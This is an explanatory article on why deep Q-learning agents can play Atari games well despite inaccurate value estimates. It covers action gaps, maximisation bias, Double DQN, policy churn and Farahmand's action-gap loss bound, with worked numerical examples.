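# Action gaps in Q-learning and why agents can act well on inaccurate values

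## How a Q-network chooses actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent estimates how much reward will follow each available action in the long run, and most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes these estimates with a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari 2600 games, using only the screen image and the score. It outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

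In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand sought to explain why, in practice, agents often perform close to the optimum even when their estimated values are far from correct. His explanation rests on the action gap, the difference between the value of the best action and that of the second-best.

### States, returns and optimal values

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. In the Atari experiments, the state was a stack of the last four screen images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and the games offered between 4 and 18 actions. The reward was the change in the score, but during training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for all the games. Even a perfect Q-value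 in such a network would therefore not predict how many points the agent would score.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after the agent takes action a in state s. The optimal state value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions available in s. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally without planning or a model of the game, by always taking the greedy action, which is the one with the highest Q* value in the current state.

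Q* satisfies an identity, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E is the average over any randomness in the rewards and transitions. The Bellman operator applies the right-hand side to any set of Q-values, replacing each one with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. Each application reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to Q*, the only set of values that the operator leaves unchanged.

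### The training loop

No one can apply the operator exactly to an Atari game, because there are too many states to list and the agent does not know the transition probabilities. DQN works from samples instead.

While it plays, the agent follows an epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. The random actions provide experience that the current estimates would never lead to. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then kept it there. The agent stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in their experiments. For every update, the algorithm draws 32 records at random from the buffer. Random draws break up the correlation between consecutive frames, which closely resemble each other, and let the algorithm use one record in many updates.

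For each record drawn, the algorithm computes a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻)

If the game ended at that step, the target is r alone. The symbol θ⁻ denotes the weights of a target network, a copy of the Q-network that the algorithm holds fixed between periodic updates. The target network is part of the 2015 version of DQN, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that it and the replay buffer both dramatically improved performance. The update then adjusts the current weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error (y − Q(s,a; θ))².

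The target includes the network's own estimate of the value of the next state, s′. This is called bootstrapping, and it distinguishes Q-learning from ordinary supervised learning, where the labels are fixed before training begins. An error in the value of s′ carries over into the target for the current state, s, which is one reason the size of the values matters during training.

The squared error used to train a Q-network depends on its estimate for the action the agent took, not on its estimates for the other actions in that state. When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest estimate, so only the ranking of the actions matters. No term in the loss rewards a correct ranking, which has to come as a by-product of fitting many individual values.

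### Gaps, advantages and two kinds of error

The action gap in a state is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values. The gap computed from Q* describes the task and can differ widely from the gap computed from the learned values, which describes the network.

A related quantity, the advantage of an action, is Q(s,a) minus V(s), where V(s) is the highest action value in the state. The best action has advantage zero and the rest have negative advantages, so the gap is the size of the second-best action's advantage. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) uses the same difference with its sign reversed, V minus Q. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of storing state values and advantages separately to Leemon Baird's "advantage updating" of 1993,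 which keeps one value per state and one advantage per action.

In practice, the part of the value that all actions share can be much larger than the differences between actions. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a measurement on the game Seaquest in which a trained network's average action value was 15 and its average action gap was 0.04.

Errors divide in the same way. Write the learned value as

Q(s,a) = Q*(s,a) + b(s) + e(s,a)

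where b(s) is the average error over the actions in the state and e(s,a) is whatever remains for each action. The first term is the shared error, the second the relative error. Now compare two actions, a and a′. Subtracting one learned value from the other gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a′)] + [e(s,a) − e(s,a′)]

and b(s) has gone. It can be a hundred or a million, positive or negative, and different in every state, and the greedy action in each state stays the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the point in their discussion of overestimation: if all values were uniformly higher, the preferences among actions would survive and there would be no reason to expect a worse policy.

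Multiplying all the values in a state by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. (A negative number would reverse the ranking, and zero would make every action tie.) But it does change the learned gap. Values ten times as large have gaps ten times as wide, and if the errors are also ten times as large, they are just as likely to change the agent's choice. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the absolute value of the average Q-value when they compare networks whose values differ in scale.

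What does change the choice is a difference between errors. For a worse action to overtake the best one, its error must exceed the best action's error by more than the true difference in value between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, turn this into a probability. They assume errors that average out to zero, so that no estimate is biased in either direction, and write the chance of a wrong choice as the chance that the difference between two errors exceeds the action gap in Q*. Unbiased noise is thus enough to make an agent choose badly where the gap is small. (For actions further down the ranking than the runner-up, the difference has to exceed a larger shortfall than the gap.)

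### The half-gap rule

An agent that acts greedily picks the best action in a state if every learned value there is off by less than half the action gap. Let a* be the best action in state s, and let g be the gap in Q* there. The learned value of a* is more than Q*(s,a*) − g/2. Any other action has a true value at least g lower than that of a*, so its learned value is less than Q*(s,a*) − g + g/2 = Q*(s,a*) − g/2. The learned value of a* is therefore the highest.

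Farahmand states the rule in words for a state with two actions, and adds that once the error is below the threshold, its exact size doesn't affect which action is selected. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning*, prove a version for any finite number of actions, assuming there is only one optimal policy. They show that the greedy policy is optimal in every state if every Q-value is off by less than half the smallest gap in any state. This condition is much stricter than the single-state rule, because a single state whose two best actions have nearly equal values limits the error allowed in all the others.

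The error threshold can't be raised above half the action gap, g, without knowing more about the errors. If the network underestimates the best action's value by g/2 and overestimates the second-best action's value by g/2, the two estimates tie, and larger errors in the same directions reverse their order. If the estimate for the best action is exact, the network must overestimate the second-best action's value by g to produce a tie.

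The guarantee is sufficient but far from necessary, because it treats every error as if it might be relative. Since b(s) drops out of all comparisons between actions, we can subtract any common amount from the errors before applying the rule. The best amount to subtract is the midpoint between the largest and smallest errors. The condition then becomes that these two errors differ by less than g, however far the values as a whole have drifted from the truth.

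When the gap is narrow, though, taking the runner-up instead of the best action loses almost no value at that step. Farahmand illustrated both wide and narrow gaps on a conference slide with photographs of food. One choice is easy even for someone who cannot say exactly how good each option is, while in the other it is "not a big deal" to choose wrongly.

### A state with three actions

Suppose a state has three actions with true values of 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0. Their advantages are 0, −0.2 and −3.0. The gap in Q* is 0.2, so by the half-gap rule a network will pick the best action if every estimate is off by less than 0.1. Three hypothetical networks estimate the values as follows.

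| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Network A | 110.0 | 109.8 | 107.0 | 1 |
| Error of A | +100 | +100 | +100 | |
| Network B | 9.85 | 9.95 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Error of B | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | |
| Network C | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Error of C | −9.00 | −8.82 | −6.30 | |

Network A's error is a thousand times the tolerance, but it still chooses correctly because every estimate is too high by the same amount, 100. Network B has no shared error, since its errors average to zero, and each of its estimates is within two per cent of the true value. But its errors for the first two actions have opposite signs and differ by 0.30, more than the gap of 0.2, so it wrongly ranks the second action highest. B is still more than 600,000 times better than A when scored by squared error against the true values, the usual way to score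 a set of estimates.

Network C's estimates are the true values divided by ten. Its errors vary between actions, so part of them is relative error, but the ordering holds because the error for action 2 exceeds that for action 1 by only 0.18, just short of the 0.2 needed to reverse them. C's choice is still easier to reverse than A's, because its learned gap is 0.02, against 0.2 for A. A later update that moved C's first two estimates towards each other by slightly more than 0.01 each would change the choice.

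B's mistake lowers the expected return only from 10 to 9.8 if the agent plays optimally afterwards. The agent would take the third action, which would lower the expected return by 3.0, only if the errors differed by more than 3.0.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a trained network would end up like A rather than B. Real networks do tend to overestimate, as Nagarajan and colleagues found for DQN in all 57 Atari games they tested. But overestimation protects the choice of action only to the extent that the actions in a state share the same error, and the loss function does not directly make them share it. This leaves the question of why agents so often play well despite bad estimates. A second question is in what sense network A's value of 110 is an estimate of the return, when the best return the agent can expect is 10 and the network acts just as it would with the correct value.

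## How wrong the values are, and how stable the chosen action is

The target in Q-learning contains a maximum over the estimated values of the next actions, and this maximum tends to be too high. An action can have the highest estimate because it is the best one or because its estimate happens to be too high, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers call this maximisation bias, and it arises even when the estimates in a state are correct on average.

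Suppose four actions are each worth 10 and a network estimates their values as 11, 11, 11 and 7. The estimates average 10, but Q-learning uses the highest one, so the target for the previous state is too high by 1, slightly discounted.

### Why the maximum comes out too high

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower limit on this bias. They considered a state in which all m actions have the same true value V*(s), the errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is some positive number C. Then

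max Q(s,a) ≥ V*(s) + √(C/(m − 1))

In the example, the errors are +1, +1, +1 and −3. Their squares average 3, so the limit is √(3/3) = 1, which equals the surplus. The proof is by contradiction. If every error were below the limit, the positive errors would have a small sum. The negative errors must cancel that sum, so they would also be small, and the squares could not average C.

The theorem requires only that the errors in a state's action values add up to zero, which means that the values have no shared error. The errors don't have to be random or independent. Taking the maximum turns these purely relative errors in one state into a positive error in the target for another.

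The lower limit shrinks as the number of actions grows, but the typical bias gets larger. If the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the chance that one of them is at most x is (1 + x)/2, and the chance that all m are at most x is that number to the power m. Averaging the largest error over this distribution gives an expected bias of

(m − 1)/(m + 1)

For errors between −1 and 1, the bias is a third for two actions, 0.6 for four and about 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick. For errors between −ε and ε, it is ε times as large. Multiplying the bias by γ gives the overestimate in the target, a result that van Hasselt and colleagues credit to Thrun and Schwartz (1993).

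Taking the maximum inflates values most when the actions are equally good, which is also when the choice of action matters least. If one action were better than all the others by more than 2, errors between −1 and 1 could never change which action ranks highest. The maximum would then always be the estimate for the best action, whose error averages zero, so there would be no bias.

Q-learning can also overestimate values when the game has no noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate polynomial to each of ten actions with identical true values. Each fit used exact values at a handful of states, with different states left out for different actions. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value. A more flexible polynomial matched all its samples but strayed further between them, which made the overestimation worse. This matters for neural networks, which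 are flexible and always have limited data.

### Predicted and obtained returns in Atari

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. If the first set overrates an action by accident, the second may well not. Double DQN applies the idea with a network that DQN already has, the target network:

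y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′,a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here argmax is the action with the highest value. The current network, with weights θ, picks the action, and the target network, with weights θ⁻, evaluates it. In DQN the target network both picks and evaluates the action.

To measure the bias in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues (AAAI 2016) trained both algorithms on 49 Atari games. At intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best policy it had learned and averaged the actual discounted return from each state. Without bias, the two averages would agree at the end of training.

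DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Pong they were only slightly too high, and DQN played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew so large that plotting them required a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN predicted its returns much more accurately and learned more steadily in both games.

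Double DQN also scored better than DQN overall. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 per cent, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent and the mean from 241.1 to 330.3 per cent. Some games changed far more, such as Double Dunk, which went from 17 to 397 per cent.

The two algorithms differed only in the target, and van Hasselt and colleagues kept settings that others had tuned for DQN, so the comparison is good evidence that DQN's target was doing harm. It is weaker evidence about how the target did harm, because the averages measure only the size of the values, not whether the network overrated the runner-up as much as the best action. Changing the target alters both the error shared across actions and the error in their relative values, so the scores may have risen because the ranking improved, with the lower values as a by-product.

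### Values that no return could reach

Bootstrapping can inflate values even without a maximum. In a standard example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), two states have estimated values w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If w is 1 and γ is 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so an update raises w towards 1.98. This also raises the value of the second state, and therefore the next target. w grows forever if the algorithm updates only the first state, but shrinks to zero if it updates each state as often as the agent visits it.

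The example combines function approximation (one weight serves several states), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, in which the data don't come from the policy that the algorithm is evaluating. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. DQN has all three, so its success needs explaining.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for the effect in 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings in each game, with three runs of about 20 million frames per combination. Because they limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and set γ to 0.99, no return could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They recorded a "soft divergence" whenever a Q-value went beyond 100 in either direction.

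No run diverged without limit, but impossible values were common. They appeared in 61 per cent of runs that used plain Q-learning, and in 94 per cent of runs that bootstrapped after a single step. When the algorithm added up ten actual rewards before bootstrapping, the share fell to 21 per cent. Double Q-learning with a target network produced impossible values in about 10 per cent of runs. Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100.

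The 61 per cent figure is for plain Q-learning, which had no target network in this experiment. It doesn't describe DQN, and the variant that matches DQN was one of the two most stable. The threshold is also crude, because one extreme value in one state was enough to cross it, while a network could overestimate true values of around 15 sixfold and stay under it.

Soft divergence tended to come with low scores, but the agent still played reasonably well in some plain Q-learning runs with values around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the actions was "roughly preserved" in these runs, though they inferred this from the scores and did not check the ranking directly. These runs are the closest match in the experiments to Network A from the earlier example, which was wrong by 100 and still chose correctly. The plot also shows only one median value and one median score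 for each set of runs across the 57 games, so the highest values and the best scores may come from different games.

Larger networks gave the best scores in the experiment, but with plain Q-learning they also produced the most impossible values. The best combination of settings used plain Q-learning, the rule most prone to soft divergence, but with a ten-step return, which makes soft divergence rarer. A high value is therefore a warning sign, but a poor guide to how well a particular agent plays.

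### Does less overestimation mean better play?

Double DQN's two networks are not independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned almost no reward.

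Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions, each on a different batch of experience. To compute its target, each function picks an action and takes that action's value from the other function. In the standard version, the two functions share every network layer except the last. The agent acts on the average of their values.

They measured overestimation more directly than the 2016 study had. At each evaluation, they took the average Q-value of the agent's chosen actions and subtracted the average discounted return that followed. Both numbers therefore come from the same policy at the same point in training, and both use the limited rewards that the network had learned to predict.

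In the revised version of the paper, Deep Double Q-learning does better than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and overestimates less on 42. Its aggregate score, an average over the middle half of the results, is 31 per cent higher. This gain doesn't seem to come from Deep Double Q-learning making half as many updates to the network, because Double DQN didn't improve when Nagarajan and colleagues halved its updates too.

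Overestimation did not fall in 15 games, but the score failed to improve in only 10. The agent therefore improved in at least five games without a reduction in overestimation, so reducing overestimation was not necessary for a higher score.

Two further versions test the idea by reducing overestimation more. One gives each value function its own fully connected layers and shares only the convolutional layers that process the image. The other uses two separate networks. Overestimation generally fell as the value functions shared less, until many of the estimates were too low, but the scores did not improve. The version with partly separate layers gained 32 per cent over Double DQN, about the same as the standard version, and the one with separate networks gained only 23 per cent.

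Individual games went in opposite directions. These six show the range, with scores averaged over the last three evaluations:

| Game | Double DQN | Deep Double Q-learning | Partly separate layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Defender | 7,330 | 11,725 | 28,708 | 33,471 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Alien | 2,805 | 4,315 | 3,483 | 1,811 |
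| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |

More separation improved performance tenfold in Demon Attack but ruined it in Venture, where the agent had been doing well. On a smaller set of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own store of experience. This lowered overestimation again, but scores fell slightly when the value functions shared layers and substantially when they had separate networks.

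So the size of the reduction doesn't predict the gain in score, at least across these versions. This doesn't show that overestimation is harmless. Separate networks can't learn from each other's features, and separate stores leave each function with less data, so the lower scores may be unrelated to the lower values. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or hurt depending on the situation, and they leave a general study of the relation to others.

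### A gap of 0.04

The size of the error is a poor guide to how well an agent plays, so the next step is to compare it with the action gap. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports the Seaquest figures mentioned earlier, an average value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04. Both were measured over the states visited by a network trained with Double DQN.

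By the half-gap rule, a gap of 0.04 tolerates errors of up to 0.02, about 0.13 per cent of 15. If the errors for different actions were independent, the network would have to predict the return to within that margin to be sure of choosing correctly. The Atari measurements don't suggest that any of these networks is close to that accurate.

The calculation is only a rough guide. The rule concerns the gap in Q*, while 0.04 is a gap in learned values, which might be narrower or wider. It is also an average, so most states could have gaps near zero while a few, such as those just before a collision, have large ones. Still, Wang and colleagues also conclude that small amounts of noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly.

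Despite its inaccurate values, Double DQN averaged about 16,450 points in Seaquest in Wang and colleagues' published comparison, against 68 for random play and 42,055 for a human. There are two possible explanations, both inferred from the numbers and from how the networks work.

One reason is that the errors are mostly shared across actions. All the action values in a state come from the same hidden layers, and most of a value of 15 consists of rewards that the agent will collect whichever action it takes now. If the network is too optimistic about those later rewards, it will be too optimistic about every action that leads to them. In a tuned version of Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues increased the sharing by replacing the separate constants that the last layer adds to each action value with a single constant for all actions. Scores improved, but they also changed other settings,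 so the improvement doesn't show whether the shared constant helped.

The other explanation is that most mistakes lose little reward. With γ = 0.99, an action that delayed all future rewards by one step, a fifteenth of a second of play, would reduce a value of 15 by 15 × 0.01 = 0.15. The average gap in Seaquest is about a quarter of that. If the learned gaps are anywhere near the true ones, taking the second-best action in a typical state loses less than a one-step delay would.

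Wang and colleagues' dueling network offers some support. It has one branch for the state value and another for the advantages of the actions, and adds the two. In the driving game Enduro, they traced which parts of the screen affected each branch. The value branch responded to the road ahead and the score. The advantage branch responded strongly when a car was immediately in front, and hardly at all when the road was clear and steering left or right made little difference.

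The explanations are compatible, but they imply different behavior during training. If errors are mostly shared across actions, the values can drift up and down while the greedy action stays the same. The greedy action can also change repeatedly with little effect on the score, if the actions chosen by mistake are mostly nearly as good as the best one.

### How often the greedy action changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the greedy action. They compared the current network with the target network when the target was exactly one update behind, which happens once after each refresh. They gave both networks the same states from the replay buffer and counted how often the greedy actions differed.

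A single update to Double DQN, which uses only 32 recorded steps, changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states, averaged over 15 Atari games. For R2D2, an agent with a recurrent network, different training settings and 192 parallel players, the figure was about 6 per cent. At roughly 10 per cent per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state.

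Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in a tenth of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but the measured number is about one.

Churn, or change in the chosen action, continues after the agent has learned to play. Late in training, after scores had levelled off, each update still changed the action in about 5 per cent of states, including in Pong, where play was arguably optimal by then. Most of these changes can't be improvements, because there was hardly anything left to improve. A steady policy isn't necessarily a good one, either. In Freeway, one of three runs reached a high score and the other two collapsed to zero, and the collapsed runs had much less churn.

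The agent's switches didn't concentrate on actions that do the same thing throughout a game, even when Schaul and colleagues added two extra copies of every action. In Pong, for example, only up, down and staying still matter, so many of the 18 joystick actions are duplicates. The result rules out such duplicates as the explanation for the switching, but not actions that happen to make no difference in the current state, such as moving the paddle while the ball is far away.

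Catch is a toy game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. It has few enough states to compute Q* exactly and see where the true action gap is zero. Averaged over 1,000 runs, changes in the greedy action late in training were concentrated in the states with no gap, mostly those with the ball still high up. In states where the choice of action decided whether the paddle would reach the ball, the greedy action changed less and less often as training went on.

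This is the best evidence here that the agent's mistakes lose little value, since it uses true gaps instead of learned ones. However, it comes from a small game. No one can compute Q* for Seaquest, so we don't know how much of the churn in Atari is equally harmless. Steady scores in Pong and other games suggest that much of it is, because an agent that kept switching to much worse actions would lose points.

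The popular summary of Q-learning's success, that the values are wrong but the ordering is right, is therefore only partly true. If the greedy action in a state alternates between two actions of different value, the ordering is wrong at least some of the time. The summary fits states with a wide action gap, where the best action tends to stay ranked first. In other states, the agent plays well even though the ordering is often arbitrary and may change at the next update.

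### What the churn does to learning

To see why one update disturbs so many states, consider how a network changes. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) approximate the change in the value of an action ā in a state s̄ that was not in the training batch. If the update trained action a in state s, the change is about

α · k(s̄,ā; s,a) · δ(s,a)

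Here α is the step size and δ is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The factor k measures how strongly the two values depend on the same weights. It would be zero in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so no other value would change, but it is rarely zero in a neural network.

The formula also relates churn to shared and relative error. An update changes the difference between the values of two actions in s̄ by αδ times the difference between their k factors. If the factors are equal, both values move by the same amount and their order is preserved, however large the movement. If the factors differ, the learned gap widens or narrows, and a small change can reverse a gap of 0.04.

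Experiments by Schaul and colleagues suggest that the network is the main cause of churn. They continued training partly trained agents on data from a fixed policy, then also replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns the agent had actually obtained. Churn hardly changed in either case. It dropped sharply only when they restricted training to a linear function, though it also fell under advantage learning, a rule that widens the learned gaps.

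Churn also affects later updates. When the values of the next state change, the maximum may select a different action there, and the following update then trains towards a different target. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect, in which churn from one update biases later ones and the errors can build up during training. To reduce it, they take a second batch of states at each update and penalise changes to the network's outputs for those states. They report less churn and better learning in several kinds of agent, including value-based ones.

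That seems to conflict with another finding by Schaul and colleagues, that churn can be useful. An agent whose greedy action keeps changing tries different actions even without random ones. In many Atari games, Double DQN learned well with its random actions switched off after the start of training. When it also chose its actions using the target network, which stays fixed for thousands of updates, performance collapsed in most games.

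But training produces much more churn than an agent needs for exploration. Schaul and colleagues left the learning unchanged and had the agent act on a separate copy of the network, which they refreshed less often. When they refreshed it about every 1,000 updates, the agent kept most of the benefit of churn. A method could therefore remove a good deal of churn from the updates and still leave enough variety in the agent's behaviour.

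## Why a good policy can come from inaccurate values

A policy's loss is the expected return of an optimal policy minus the policy's own expected return. For a greedy agent, this loss depends on how often the agent makes a wrong choice and how bad each wrong choice is.

### The classical bound

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that an agent with nearly correct values can't do arbitrarily badly. Suppose no Q-value differs from Q* by more than ε. (Here ε is the size of the error, not the exploration rate.) The loss of the greedy policy, from any state, is then at most

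2ε/(1 − γ)

A network with errors of at most ε can underrate the best action by up to ε and overrate another by up to ε, so the action it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε if it chooses wrongly once and acts optimally afterwards, but it may keep choosing wrongly. If L is the largest loss from any state, the later mistakes add at most γL. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

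With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 for an error of 0.1. In the Atari experiments that limited rewards to between −1 and 1, all returns lay between −100 and 100, so no loss could exceed 200. The bound already allows a loss of 200 at an error of 1, so it is uninformative for any larger error.

Some agents lose nearly as much as the bound allows. Suppose a state has two actions. "Collect" gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while "wait" gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting once and then collecting is worth 9.9, so the gap in Q* is 0.1. Now suppose a network estimates 9.94 for collecting and 9.96 for waiting. Both estimates are off by only 0.06, but the agent waits every time and never collects the 10. The bound allows a loss of 2 × 0.06/0.01 = 12. If the errors were just above 0.05, the agent could still wait forever,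 and the bound would be just above 10.

A worst case has to closely resemble this example. The network must underestimate the best action and overestimate the alternative, the true gap must be nearly twice the error, and each mistake must lead to another state where the same thing happens. The errors must also persist. With further training, the target for waiting would be 0.99 × 9.96 = 9.86, and the updates would soon push its estimated value below that of collecting.

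Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little return and still fail at its task. If a reward of 1 is 200 steps away and γ is 0.95, its discounted value is about 0.00004, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost no return.

### Adding up the mistakes

The loss can also be calculated exactly. Call V*(s) − Q*(s,a) the shortfall of action a in state s. It is the return the agent gives up by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. The loss of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the shortfalls along its own path:

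loss = E[ shortfall₀ + γ shortfall₁ + γ² shortfall₂ + … ]

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start their analysis from this identity. In the waiting example, each step has a shortfall of 0.1, so the sum is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The learned values don't appear in the formula, so they matter only through the actions the agent chooses based on them.

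The identity also shows how small mistakes add up. The Seaquest network described earlier had an average value of 15 and an average learned gap of 0.04. If the true gaps were equally narrow, a single wrong choice would barely reduce the return, but an agent that took the second-best action at every step would lose about 0.04/0.01 = 4. To explain good play, we therefore need to know how often a wrong choice could greatly reduce the return.

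### Farahmand's theorem

Farahmand assumed that states with small gaps are rare. His theorem covers problems with two actions. Let g(s) be the gap in Q*, and draw states according to how often the optimal policy visits them in the long run. The assumption is that for some constants c and ζ (zeta), and for every t above zero,

P(0 < g(s) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ

Halving t halves the limit on the share of states with a gap of at most t when ζ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter when ζ = 2. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition always holds, because no probability exceeds 1. The condition excludes states where the gap is zero, because either action is optimal in those states.

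The theorem says that if no Q-value is off by more than ε, the average loss is at most

C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The concentrability coefficient C measures how much more often some policy could visit a state than the optimal policy does in the long run. It is the sum, over future steps, of the largest such ratio at any state, with later steps discounted. No ratio in the sum can be less than 1, so C is at least 1/(1 − γ).

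The proof first bounds the average shortfall in a single step. The half-gap rule implies that the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. By the assumption, these states make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the total. A wrong action there loses value equal to the gap, so at most 2ε. Multiplying the two limits gives c(2ε)^(1+ζ). The factor C accounts for the agent visiting states with different frequencies from the optimal policy and for the mistakes it may make at every step.

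Reducing the error therefore leaves fewer states in which the agent can go wrong and makes the remaining mistakes less harmful. If c = 1, ζ = 1 and we leave out C, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, compared with 0.2 from the argument without gaps. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.01, reduces the bound a hundredfold, to 0.0004, while the bound without gaps falls tenfold, to 0.02.

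This bound is close to the best possible. If the gaps are uniform between 0 and 1 and the errors reverse the order wherever they are large enough, the average shortfall is (2ε)²/2, half the bound. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, gives a general construction of this kind, which shows that the exponent for a single step cannot be improved without further assumptions.

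The gain is smaller if we know only the average error, which is closer to what training minimises. An average can be small even when the errors are large in the states where they change the choice of action. For the root-mean-square error, Farahmand's exponent with ζ = 1 is 4/3 instead of 2, so reducing the error tenfold reduces the bound about 22-fold. For the mean absolute error the exponent is 1, so the bound shrinks no faster than it would without the gap assumption.

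Concentrability is also a serious restriction. In the waiting example, the optimal policy collects at once and spends none of its long-run time in the state where the other agent waits forever, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The same is likely in a video game, where a weak player sees many screens that a perfect player never would. Farahmand also states, without proof, a version for the worst starting state that has 1/(1 − γ) in place of C. The waiting example is a counterexample to that version if the gap assumption still covers only the states that the optimal policy visits.

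### A chain of 500 states

Farahmand illustrated the theorem with a random walk along a line of 500 states and a discount factor of 0.95. The problem is small enough for value iteration, which starts with a set of values and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator. After each iteration, he compared the largest error in the Q-values with the average loss of the greedy policy.

The error fell roughly as 0.95^k, where k is the number of iterations, as the theory of the Bellman operator predicts. The loss fell roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At these rates, 50 iterations reduce the error to about 7.7 per cent of its initial size and the loss to about 0.9 per cent. After 100 iterations, the error is down to about 0.6 per cent and the loss to about 0.008 per cent.

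Farahmand also plotted the distribution of the gaps in this problem and found that very few were close to zero. The exponent of 1.85 would match the theorem with ζ = 0.85 if the bound were exact, but he did not estimate ζ separately, so the match isn't an independent test of the theorem.

The fast decline may have another cause. The errors came from stopping value iteration early, not from noise or a neural network. Stopping early leaves out rewards in the distant future. Both actions in a state lead to many of the same distant rewards, so much of the error may have been shared between them and therefore harmless. The experiment shows that the policy became good long before the values did, but not how much of this was due to the gaps.

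### Close decisions in classification

The idea behind the theorem comes from statistics. Suppose a program has to decide whether an email is spam. The best rule is to label it spam if the probability of spam, given the text, is above one half. A program that estimates 0.6 when the true probability is 0.95 still chooses the more likely label. If the true probability is 0.51, an error of 0.02 can change the label, but the new label is almost as likely to be correct.

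Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) introduced the margin condition, or low-noise condition, which limits how often the probability lies close to one half. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) used such a condition to show that classifiers can improve faster than the probability estimates behind them. Farahmand adapted their proof, replacing the distance from one half with the action gap. The main addition is the concentrability coefficient, which the classification proof doesn't need because a classifier's mistakes don't affect which email arrives next.

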